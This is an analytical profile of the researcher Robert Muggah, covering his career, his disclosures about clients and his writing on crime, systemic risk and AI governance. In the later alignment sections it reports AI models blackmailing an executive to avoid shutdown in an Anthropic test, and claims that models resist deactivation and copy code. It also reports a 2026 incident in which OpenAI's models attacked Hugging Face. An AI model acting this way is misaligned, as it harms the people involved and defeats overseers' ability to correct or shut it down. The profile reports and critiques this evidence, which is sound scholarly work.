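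Muggah has held non-resident fellowships at Princeton and the Chicago Council on Global Affairs. Non-resident fellows usually keep their main job elsewhere and contribute talks or articles. His World Economic Forum profile also describes his Robert Bosch Academy fellowship as non-resident, but this appears to be a mistake. The Robert Bosch Stiftung, the foundation behind the academy, describes the fellowship as a residency of several months in Berlin, and the academy lists his stay as January to March 2025.

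A newspaper reprint of Muggah (2025), titled *How crime in Brazil drags down the economy and heaps economic pain*, gives his affiliation as Princeton University, so a reader could easily take him for a full-time Princeton academic. Another reprint of the same article has a disclosure line naming the Igarapé Institute and SecDev, which better indicates where he works.

Muggah has advised UN agencies, the World Bank, the Inter-American Development Bank and the International Monetary Fund. The biographies rarely describe what he did for them. One exception is his work on *The Economic Costs of Crime in Brazil*, a government study for which he provided technical assistance and recommendations. He served three terms on a World Economic Forum council on the future of cities, and since 2018 he has advised on the forum's Global Risks Report, an annual ranking of threats that draws on a survey of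 experts.

The campaign group Action on Armed Violence put Muggah on its 2013 list of the 100 most influential people in its field. In 2017 he won the Lewis Perinbam Award, a Canadian prize for international development. The SecDev Foundation also won a Perinbam award in 2025, and Collings accepted it, according to the foundation's *2025 Perinbam Award* (2025).

Muggah also co-founded Bioverse, a company that uses drones and remote sensing to survey forest biodiversity, and he supports SuperNature, an urban design studio.

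### From violence to systemic risk

In the Global Observatory interview, Muggah wanted researchers to look at smaller places. He argued that national totals and thresholds such as 1,000 battle deaths hid too much, because only about one in ten of the world's 526,000 violent deaths a year happened in war zones. He also described a statistical link between violence and poor results on poverty, maternal health and primary education. If these problems worsen one another, a specialist in violence has to study the others too.

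*Terra Incognita* (2020), which he wrote with the Oxford economist Ian Goldin, takes that wider view, using 100 maps to explore global trends, including violence and inequality. In an article for the World Economic Forum, the two men wrote that the world had never been more interdependent, yet its most pressing problems were harder than ever to solve. The book received a positive review in *The Lancet*, according to the Igarapé Institute's *In the Media*. Maps are better at showing that two problems occur in the same place than at showing how one leads to the other, which is what systemic risk is about.

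Systemic risk is the risk that one failure spreads through connected systems and disrupts the whole. The standard example is a bank whose collapse leaves its lenders unable to pay their own debts. Muggah applied the idea to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in the World Economic Forum's *The war in Ukraine is triggering a re-evaluation of global systemic risk* (2022).

He began by noting that Russia and Ukraine together supplied about 30 per cent of the world's wheat exports and 20 per cent of its corn exports. War disrupted planting and harvests, while sanctions unsettled energy markets. Cereal prices rose by 17 per cent between February and March. Poor households were hit hardest because they spend so much of their budgets on food and electricity, and governments that relied on imports struggled to pay for them. Muggah pointed to unrest or financial trouble in Egypt, Tunisia, Peru and Sri Lanka,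 which had no part in the war.

The article's account of how shocks spread through connected systems held up better than its forecast. Sri Lanka's president fled the country in July 2022 after mass protests over shortages, although years of domestic mismanagement had also contributed. But Muggah wrote that "the worst is yet to come" and thought a recession in Europe and the United States very likely, and the United States avoided one. World food prices had already peaked that spring, and a deal brokered by the UN and Turkey soon reopened Ukrainian ports to grain ships. The article gives less weight to the way connected systems also let buyers find other suppliers.

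He advised holding larger stocks, building spare capacity and moving supply chains to friendly countries, a practice known as "friend-shoring". Larger stocks protect against most kinds of disruption. Friend-shoring is riskier because, although it reduces dependence on a hostile government, a company that buys from fewer countries is more exposed to a drought or an epidemic in one of them.

Muggah also urged governments and businesses to use data and advanced analytics to forecast threats. Only three months earlier, Muggah and Whitlock (2022) had given reasons for caution in *Reflections on the Evolution of Conflict Early Warning*, a review of four decades of systems for predicting political violence. Reliable real-time data were scarce, conflict changes the conditions that modellers use to predict it, and governments often lacked the will to act even on good evidence. Better software cannot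 fix that last problem. In the article on Ukraine, for example, Muggah wrote that most decision-makers were too busy with current problems to plan for the next year's food shortages.

### What he discloses about clients

SecDev sells the kind of forecasting that the 2022 article recommends. Muggah's role at the firm appeared with his name, so readers could see the connection. StrategicRISK, a trade magazine for corporate risk managers, included his role when it summarised the article.

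His corporate clients are harder to trace. His current World Economic Forum profile lists ByteDance, Google and Meta among the companies he has advised over two decades. An older version lists McKinsey but no technology companies, and Small Wars Journal lists Google and Uber. None of these sources gives dates, fees or subjects. ByteDance developed TikTok and Meta owns Facebook, so those two entries may refer to SecDev's advice on extremist content, or he may have advised the companies separately.

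The disclosures show that Muggah has had professional relationships with companies whose products he writes about, but a reader might not learn this where his articles are published. His Project Syndicate author page, which lists a 2023 article on AI in the Global South, gives his roles at the Igarapé Institute, SecDev and the World Economic Forum but no corporate clients. It also lists an article in favour of an Amazon "bioeconomy", an economy built on forest products and services, without mentioning Bioverse. That omission seems more serious, because a company that surveys forests could gain directly from such a policy.

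Muggah's advisory work does not mean that any client paid for an article or changed its argument. Readers also can't tell whether he was working for a technology company when he wrote about the industry. The absence of technology companies from the older profile doesn't establish when he worked for them, because people choose which clients to list.

By about 2019, Muggah's biographies listed McKinsey among those he advised, and in 2018 he had relied on the firm's research for his 40 per cent claim about crime. He may have trusted the number because he knew the firm, or because it was prominent and suited his argument. The biographies do not show which, but the figure was worth checking in either case.

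He made a fuller disclosure in Americas Quarterly, which published his article about *The Economic Costs of Crime in Brazil* with a note below it that he had assisted with the study. An equivalent note on his technology policy articles would name any company that he or SecDev had advised and that the proposals would affect, with the subject and dates of the work.

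## From crime prediction to AI governance

Muggah came to AI governance through crime forecasting. CrimeRadar had raised questions about bias, secrecy and accountability, and the same questions arose wherever governments in poorer countries bought predictive software. To work on them, the Igarapé Institute and New America, a Washington think tank, convened the Global Task Force on Predictive Analytics. Predictive analytics uses statistics or machine learning to forecast events from past data. Within three years, Muggah was writing about machines that might match or exceed human intelligence.

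### The task force

Muggah's World Economic Forum profile dates the task force to 2022, but its members held their first discussion in March 2023, so he probably began organising it in 2022. The 15 members included technologists, ethicists, researchers and activists. The Global Innovation Fund, a non-profit that backs development projects in poorer countries, paid part of the cost.

Muggah, Seiler and LaForge (2024) write in *Global Task Force on Predictive Analytics for Security and Sustainable Development* that governments were adopting predictive tools for policing, transport and the fight against illegal logging, while the debate about ethics took place mostly in North America and Western Europe. The task force aimed to define first principles for using such tools in the Global South, the lower- and middle-income countries of Latin America, Africa and Asia. It discussed general concerns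 in March, the design of algorithms in June and their deployment in October. Members spoke under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. The rule encourages frankness, but it also keeps outsiders from seeing which members disagreed with a recommendation.

The background papers gave a good reason for the project. Six large American technology companies together had three AI labs in Africa and none in Latin America, and 68 per cent of their AI staff worked in the United States. A police force in Rio or Nairobi was therefore likely to buy software from people who knew little about the city.

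In the papers, Muggah and colleagues also discussed alignment, which usually means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. They called this "direct" alignment and added "social" alignment, which concerns the system's effects on everyone else. A crime forecast can send patrols where a commander wants them and still harm a neighbourhood through the feedback loops Muggah had warned about in 2018.

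### From forecasts to chatbots

In March 2023, Muggah and his co-authors published *AI and the Global South* in Project Syndicate, calling for the Global South to help set the first principles of AI governance. They began with ChatGPT, which had attracted 100 million monthly users within weeks. They described its success as the moment when "predictive artificial intelligence went mainstream" and expected new applications to estimate the probability of future events.

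This overstated the continuity between chatbots and his earlier work. Both CrimeRadar and language models make predictions, but CrimeRadar predicted robberies, while a language model predicts the next piece of text. The harms he listed for chatbots, such as threats, disinformation and malicious code, come from what the software writes. Checking forecasts against later events is the obvious way to test a crime tool, but it does little to prevent these harms.

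### Advice for governments

The task force's work led to New America's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Efforts in the Global South* (2024), a survey of more than 470 AI laws, policies and standards. It found that a few rich countries and technology companies dominated the debate.

Giulia Neaher was the lead author of the guide that followed in April, *Responsible and Safe AI*. Neaher, Laforge and colleagues (2024) combined the task force's discussions with a review of existing policies. They divided the life of an AI system into design, development and deployment, so that a ministry could decide where to intervene. During design and development, they wanted developers to consult affected groups, use representative data, explain how their systems work and accept responsibility for harm. For deployment, they recommended local data, safeguards against misuse and continued monitoring. They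 also wanted buyers to have better information about what suppliers were selling.

The guide includes a roadmap for writing a national policy. Officials first choose a risk and decide whether they want a binding law, then appoint an expert group, consult companies and others, and revise the policy as the technology changes. This sequence is sensible for a government starting from nothing. The guide's list of about 30 possible measures is less helpful because it doesn't rank them or estimate their costs, and a small ministry could attempt only a few.

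Parts of the guide are now out of date. President Trump revoked one of its two main models, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, in January 2025. Neaher and colleagues also described the risk of AI systems acting against their creators' intentions as "largely hypothetical". In August 2024 New America and the Igarapé Institute took the argument about unequal influence to the G20. The Igarapé Institute's *New Brief Urges G20 to Bridge the Growing AI Governance Divide* called for a statement of AI governance goals that reflected the Global South's priorities.

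The Igarapé Institute's *Governance Gaps* (2025), by Sehajleen Kaur, Katherine Aguirre and Muggah, drew on a database of 734 policy documents from 78 countries and regional organisations. High-income countries produced 74 per cent of the documents, but the Global South's share of each year's documents rose from 20 per cent in 2017 to 38 per cent in 2024. Only 24 of the 734 were laws or binding agreements, and most of those were not yet in force. By January 2025 only the European Union, China and Peru had comprehensive AI laws in effect.

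One table in the bulletin appears to have the labels for low-income and upper-middle-income countries swapped. It lists 105 documents for low-income countries and three for upper-middle-income countries, but China alone had 27, and Brazil and Mexico had 11 between them, and all three are upper-middle-income countries. If so, low-income countries had produced only three documents, the number the bulletin gives for Rwanda alone, and the gap between the poorest countries and the rest is much wider than the table shows.

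The number of documents is also a poor measure of how strictly a country regulates AI. The United States had 131, more than any other country, but no binding national AI law. Peru had a law, but Kaur and colleagues noted that it focused more on economic growth than on safety.

### How AI helps criminals

In February 2025, a decade after studying gangs' use of the internet, Muggah returned to organised crime in a long *Foreign Policy* article with Misha Glenny, who wrote *McMafia*. According to Muggah's summary of their argument, reprinted in Small Wars Journal's *The Coming Golden Age of Crime* (2025), criminals were using AI to hack and cryptocurrencies to launder money and collect ransoms. Deepfakes, realistic imitations of a person's face or voice, threatened the checks that banks and hospitals use to confirm identity. Police forces were short of resources and rarely worked across borders.

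Besides technology, Muggah blamed corruption and weaker political checks, citing Trump's order to stop enforcing the American law against bribing foreign officials and his pardon of Ross Ulbricht, who founded the online drug market Silk Road. Muggah's description of cryptocurrencies as "untraceable" is too strong. Most record every payment on a public ledger, and American investigators used bitcoin's ledger to trace and seize bitcoin from Silk Road.

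Muggah (2025), in *An Inflection Point in the AI Race*, gave a more precise example of what AI offers criminals. In an experiment on spear-phishing, which uses personal details to trick someone into clicking a link, AI-written emails fooled 54 per cent of recipients, while generic scam emails fooled 12 per cent. Emails by human experts did as well as the AI's, so the advantage of AI is that a gang no longer has to pay a skilled writer for every target.

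### An inflection point

The bulletin with the phishing example came out in October 2025. Unlike the institute's earlier AI reports, it has Muggah as its only author. Its main subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Muggah also discusses superintelligence, which would far surpass people.

Muggah was careful about dating AGI. Forecasts ran from the late 2020s to the middle of the century, and he accepted that it might never arrive. As signs of progress, he pointed to reasoning across many fields, long-range planning and early forms of self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. He wasn't always consistent, though. He called AGI "a hypothesis, not a certainty" but on the next page described "nascent AGI" as already merging with other technologies.

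He was similarly undecided about whether AI was a financial bubble. Technology giants had spent about $750 billion on AI in 2025, and he cited a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study in which 95 per cent of corporate AI projects produced no measurable value. But the dot-com crash had left behind the infrastructure of the modern internet, and he thought today's data centres might prove as useful. He makes this comparison in two consecutive paragraphs, in much the same words, which suggests hurried editing.

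### Can models resist shutdown?

His most alarming evidence concerns alignment. He wrote that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had shown "signs of strategic bargaining" in tests where they faced shutdown. He said this did not prove a survival instinct, but added that many models could now resist deactivation and rewrite or copy code.

The links he provides don't support these claims. One leads to a news story about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, another to the front page of Anthropic's research site, and a third to a paper from June 2022, almost three years before either model came out.

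Better evidence was available from an experiment Anthropic published in June 2025, in which models handled email for an imaginary company. A model learned from the messages that an executive planned to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Each of the two models Muggah named threatened to expose him in 96 per cent of trials. "Bargaining" is too mild a word for this blackmail. But the researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, so the figure isn't a measure of how often this would happen in ordinary use. The threats also don't show that a model could keep itself running if engineers switched it off.

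Muggah also cited agents in Sugarscape, a simulated world, that had learned to persist in ways "uncannily akin to self-preservation". He gave no source. In the standard version of Sugarscape, agents must gather sugar to stay alive, so an agent that learns to do well will tend to protect itself. The simulation illustrates his point that survival can become a means to another goal, but it is weak evidence about AI systems used in offices.

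### Counting the odds of catastrophe

To show how widely experts disagree, Muggah included a table of eight estimates of the risk from AI. The lowest is 0.38 per cent, which a group of proven forecasters gave for extinction by 2100, and the highest is 99.9 per cent, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

The first two rows very probably report the same survey. The first is the AI Impacts survey of 2,778 researchers, with a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16 per cent. The second, which Muggah took from Wikipedia, is an unnamed 2023 survey of AI researchers, with a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 14.4 per cent. AI Impacts also ran its survey in 2023. It worded its questions differently for different respondents, and one version asked about the next 100 years, the same period as in Muggah's second row. A reader who takes the rows as separate surveys will think the 5 per cent median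 has more support than it does.

The row for AI specialists links to a page about American public opinion, although its figures, 3 per cent for extinction and 12 per cent for catastrophe, match those of specialists in the same tournament as the forecasters. The table also mixes extinction with lesser catastrophes and, in one row, a "bad" outcome. Its main point holds despite these faults, because the estimates differ enormously. But that range fits badly with Muggah's statement that optimists and pessimists broadly agree AI carries "existential peril", since forecasters who put the chance of extinction at about one in 260 may not agree.

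### Is the race unstoppable?

Muggah reported that AI companies rejected a pause because it would reward whoever fell behind. He then gave his own view that market incentives and the rivalry between the United States and China made progress "all but unstoppable". A page later he called several assumptions behind the AI race "brittle" and described cooperation as improbable but possible.

Whether both can be true depends on what second place is worth. Suppose two companies compete for profits of 100, and any racing brings a 20 per cent chance of an accident that leaves both with nothing. Each expects 50 if both go slowly and 40 if both race. A company that races alone comes first. If first place takes everything, that company expects 80 and its slower rival expects nothing, so each company races whatever the other does.

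If first place is instead worth 60 and second place 40, racing alone brings only 48, less than the 50 each company would get if both slowed down. A company would still race against a rival that raced, because 40 is better than 32. But it would slow down if it could trust the other to do the same, and inspections could provide that trust.

So progress is close to unstoppable if the winner takes all, and much less so otherwise. Muggah doubts that the winner takes all but still concludes that progress is close to unstoppable. Some of his reasons for doubt do suggest that progress would be hard to stop anyway. For instance, he mentions that hardware is becoming more efficient, which lets more companies join the race and makes any agreement harder to police.

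His claim about quantum computing has even less support. He wrote that combining it with AI could cut training times "from months to days". The only quantum source he links concerns a Google researcher's estimate of how easily a quantum computer could break RSA encryption, which supports his separate warning about encryption but not his claim about training times. Breaking RSA means finding the factors of a very large number, and quantum computers have a known, very fast method for doing that. Nobody has shown a comparable method for training large AI models.

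### Weapons and cascading failures

Muggah considered military AI one of the gravest threats to global stability. Drones could already find and strike targets with little human help. He feared that rival automated systems might respond to each other faster than people could intervene, and that using them in nuclear command or early warning would make a catastrophic mistake more likely. He cited no sources for these claims, but the mechanism is plausible, because if one side's system responds automatically to a false alarm, the other side's system may treat that response as a real attack.

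He also extended his earlier work on systemic risk to AI. If banks, power grids and hospitals all rely on the same few models, one flaw could disrupt them all at the same time. This argument is sound even if AGI is never built.

His examples are weaker. He wrote that badly aligned models had already triggered flash crashes (sudden collapses in price) in energy markets, but his link leads to a glossary entry defining "flash crash". He also mentioned sell-offs "linked to reinforcement learning agents" (trading programs that learn by trial and error), but linked to an article about automated traders that learn to collude, which may well harm investors but isn't a crash. He would have done better to present these failures as possibilities.

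### What he wanted governments to do

Muggah expected little from voluntary restraint, because companies are under pressure to be first. He wanted governments to create oversight bodies with technical staff, and to require companies to disclose how they train and use their models and to test the most advanced systems for safety before scaling them up. He also proposed tax credits for secure AI, penalties for unsafe use, and international limits on AI weapons modeled on nuclear treaties. Mandatory testing is the strongest of these ideas, because it would slow every company under the same law at once. Companies in other countries could still move faster unless their governments agreed to similar rules.

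Muggah wrote incorrectly that Washington had dismantled the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US standards agency. The framework was voluntary, and NIST still offered it. Trump had instead revoked Biden's executive order on AI, as Muggah and his co-authors had reported in June.

The bulletin covers the Global South much less than the institute's earlier reports did. Muggah briefly describes policy in Brazil and India and asks philanthropists to fund training and research in poorer countries, but most of the bulletin concerns a technology that a few American and Chinese companies were trying to build. In April 2024, he and his co-authors had called the risks of misalignment largely hypothetical, but eighteen months later he called aligning superintelligent systems "a practical and urgent imperative".

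### What changed in 2026

His description of the companies is now out of date. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading AI developers to improve their models more slowly. According to Goertzel's *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly co-signed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did so more cautiously. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) treated these as new commitments.

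So far the plan is only a commitment. Ben Goertzel, a veteran AGI researcher, expected it to fail, and the White House opposed it. Muggah's description of a government that favoured speed has therefore held up better than his description of company leaders who rejected any pause. He also suggested that scarce data might push the leading companies towards smaller, specialised models. This has not happened, and the models that Amodei wanted to slow down are large, general ones.

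Evidence on alignment now also comes from outside the controlled tests that Muggah described. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Experts still disagree about what such incidents mean. In *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026) dismissed claims of an imminent AGI apocalypse and argued that the reckless expansion of computing was a bigger threat.

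Muggah had also warned that the electricity use of all data centres would quadruple by 2030. This overstated the forecast, because the headline he linked refers only to AI data centres. The International Energy Agency expected the total to roughly double.

His own view of the race has become firmer. He had put "the AI race" in the title of his bulletin, but a few months later, in a 2026 article for the World Economic Forum, he wrote that decision-makers often describe AGI as a race and called that picture "comforting – and wrong".

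Muggah's *Leaders should plan for colliding risks, not isolated crises* treats AI as one of several dangers, opening with chief executives' worries about war, cyberattacks, AI and global warming. The World Economic Forum's *Climate Action and Waste Reduction* page dates the article to 6 August 2026, five weeks before Amodei's call for a slowdown.
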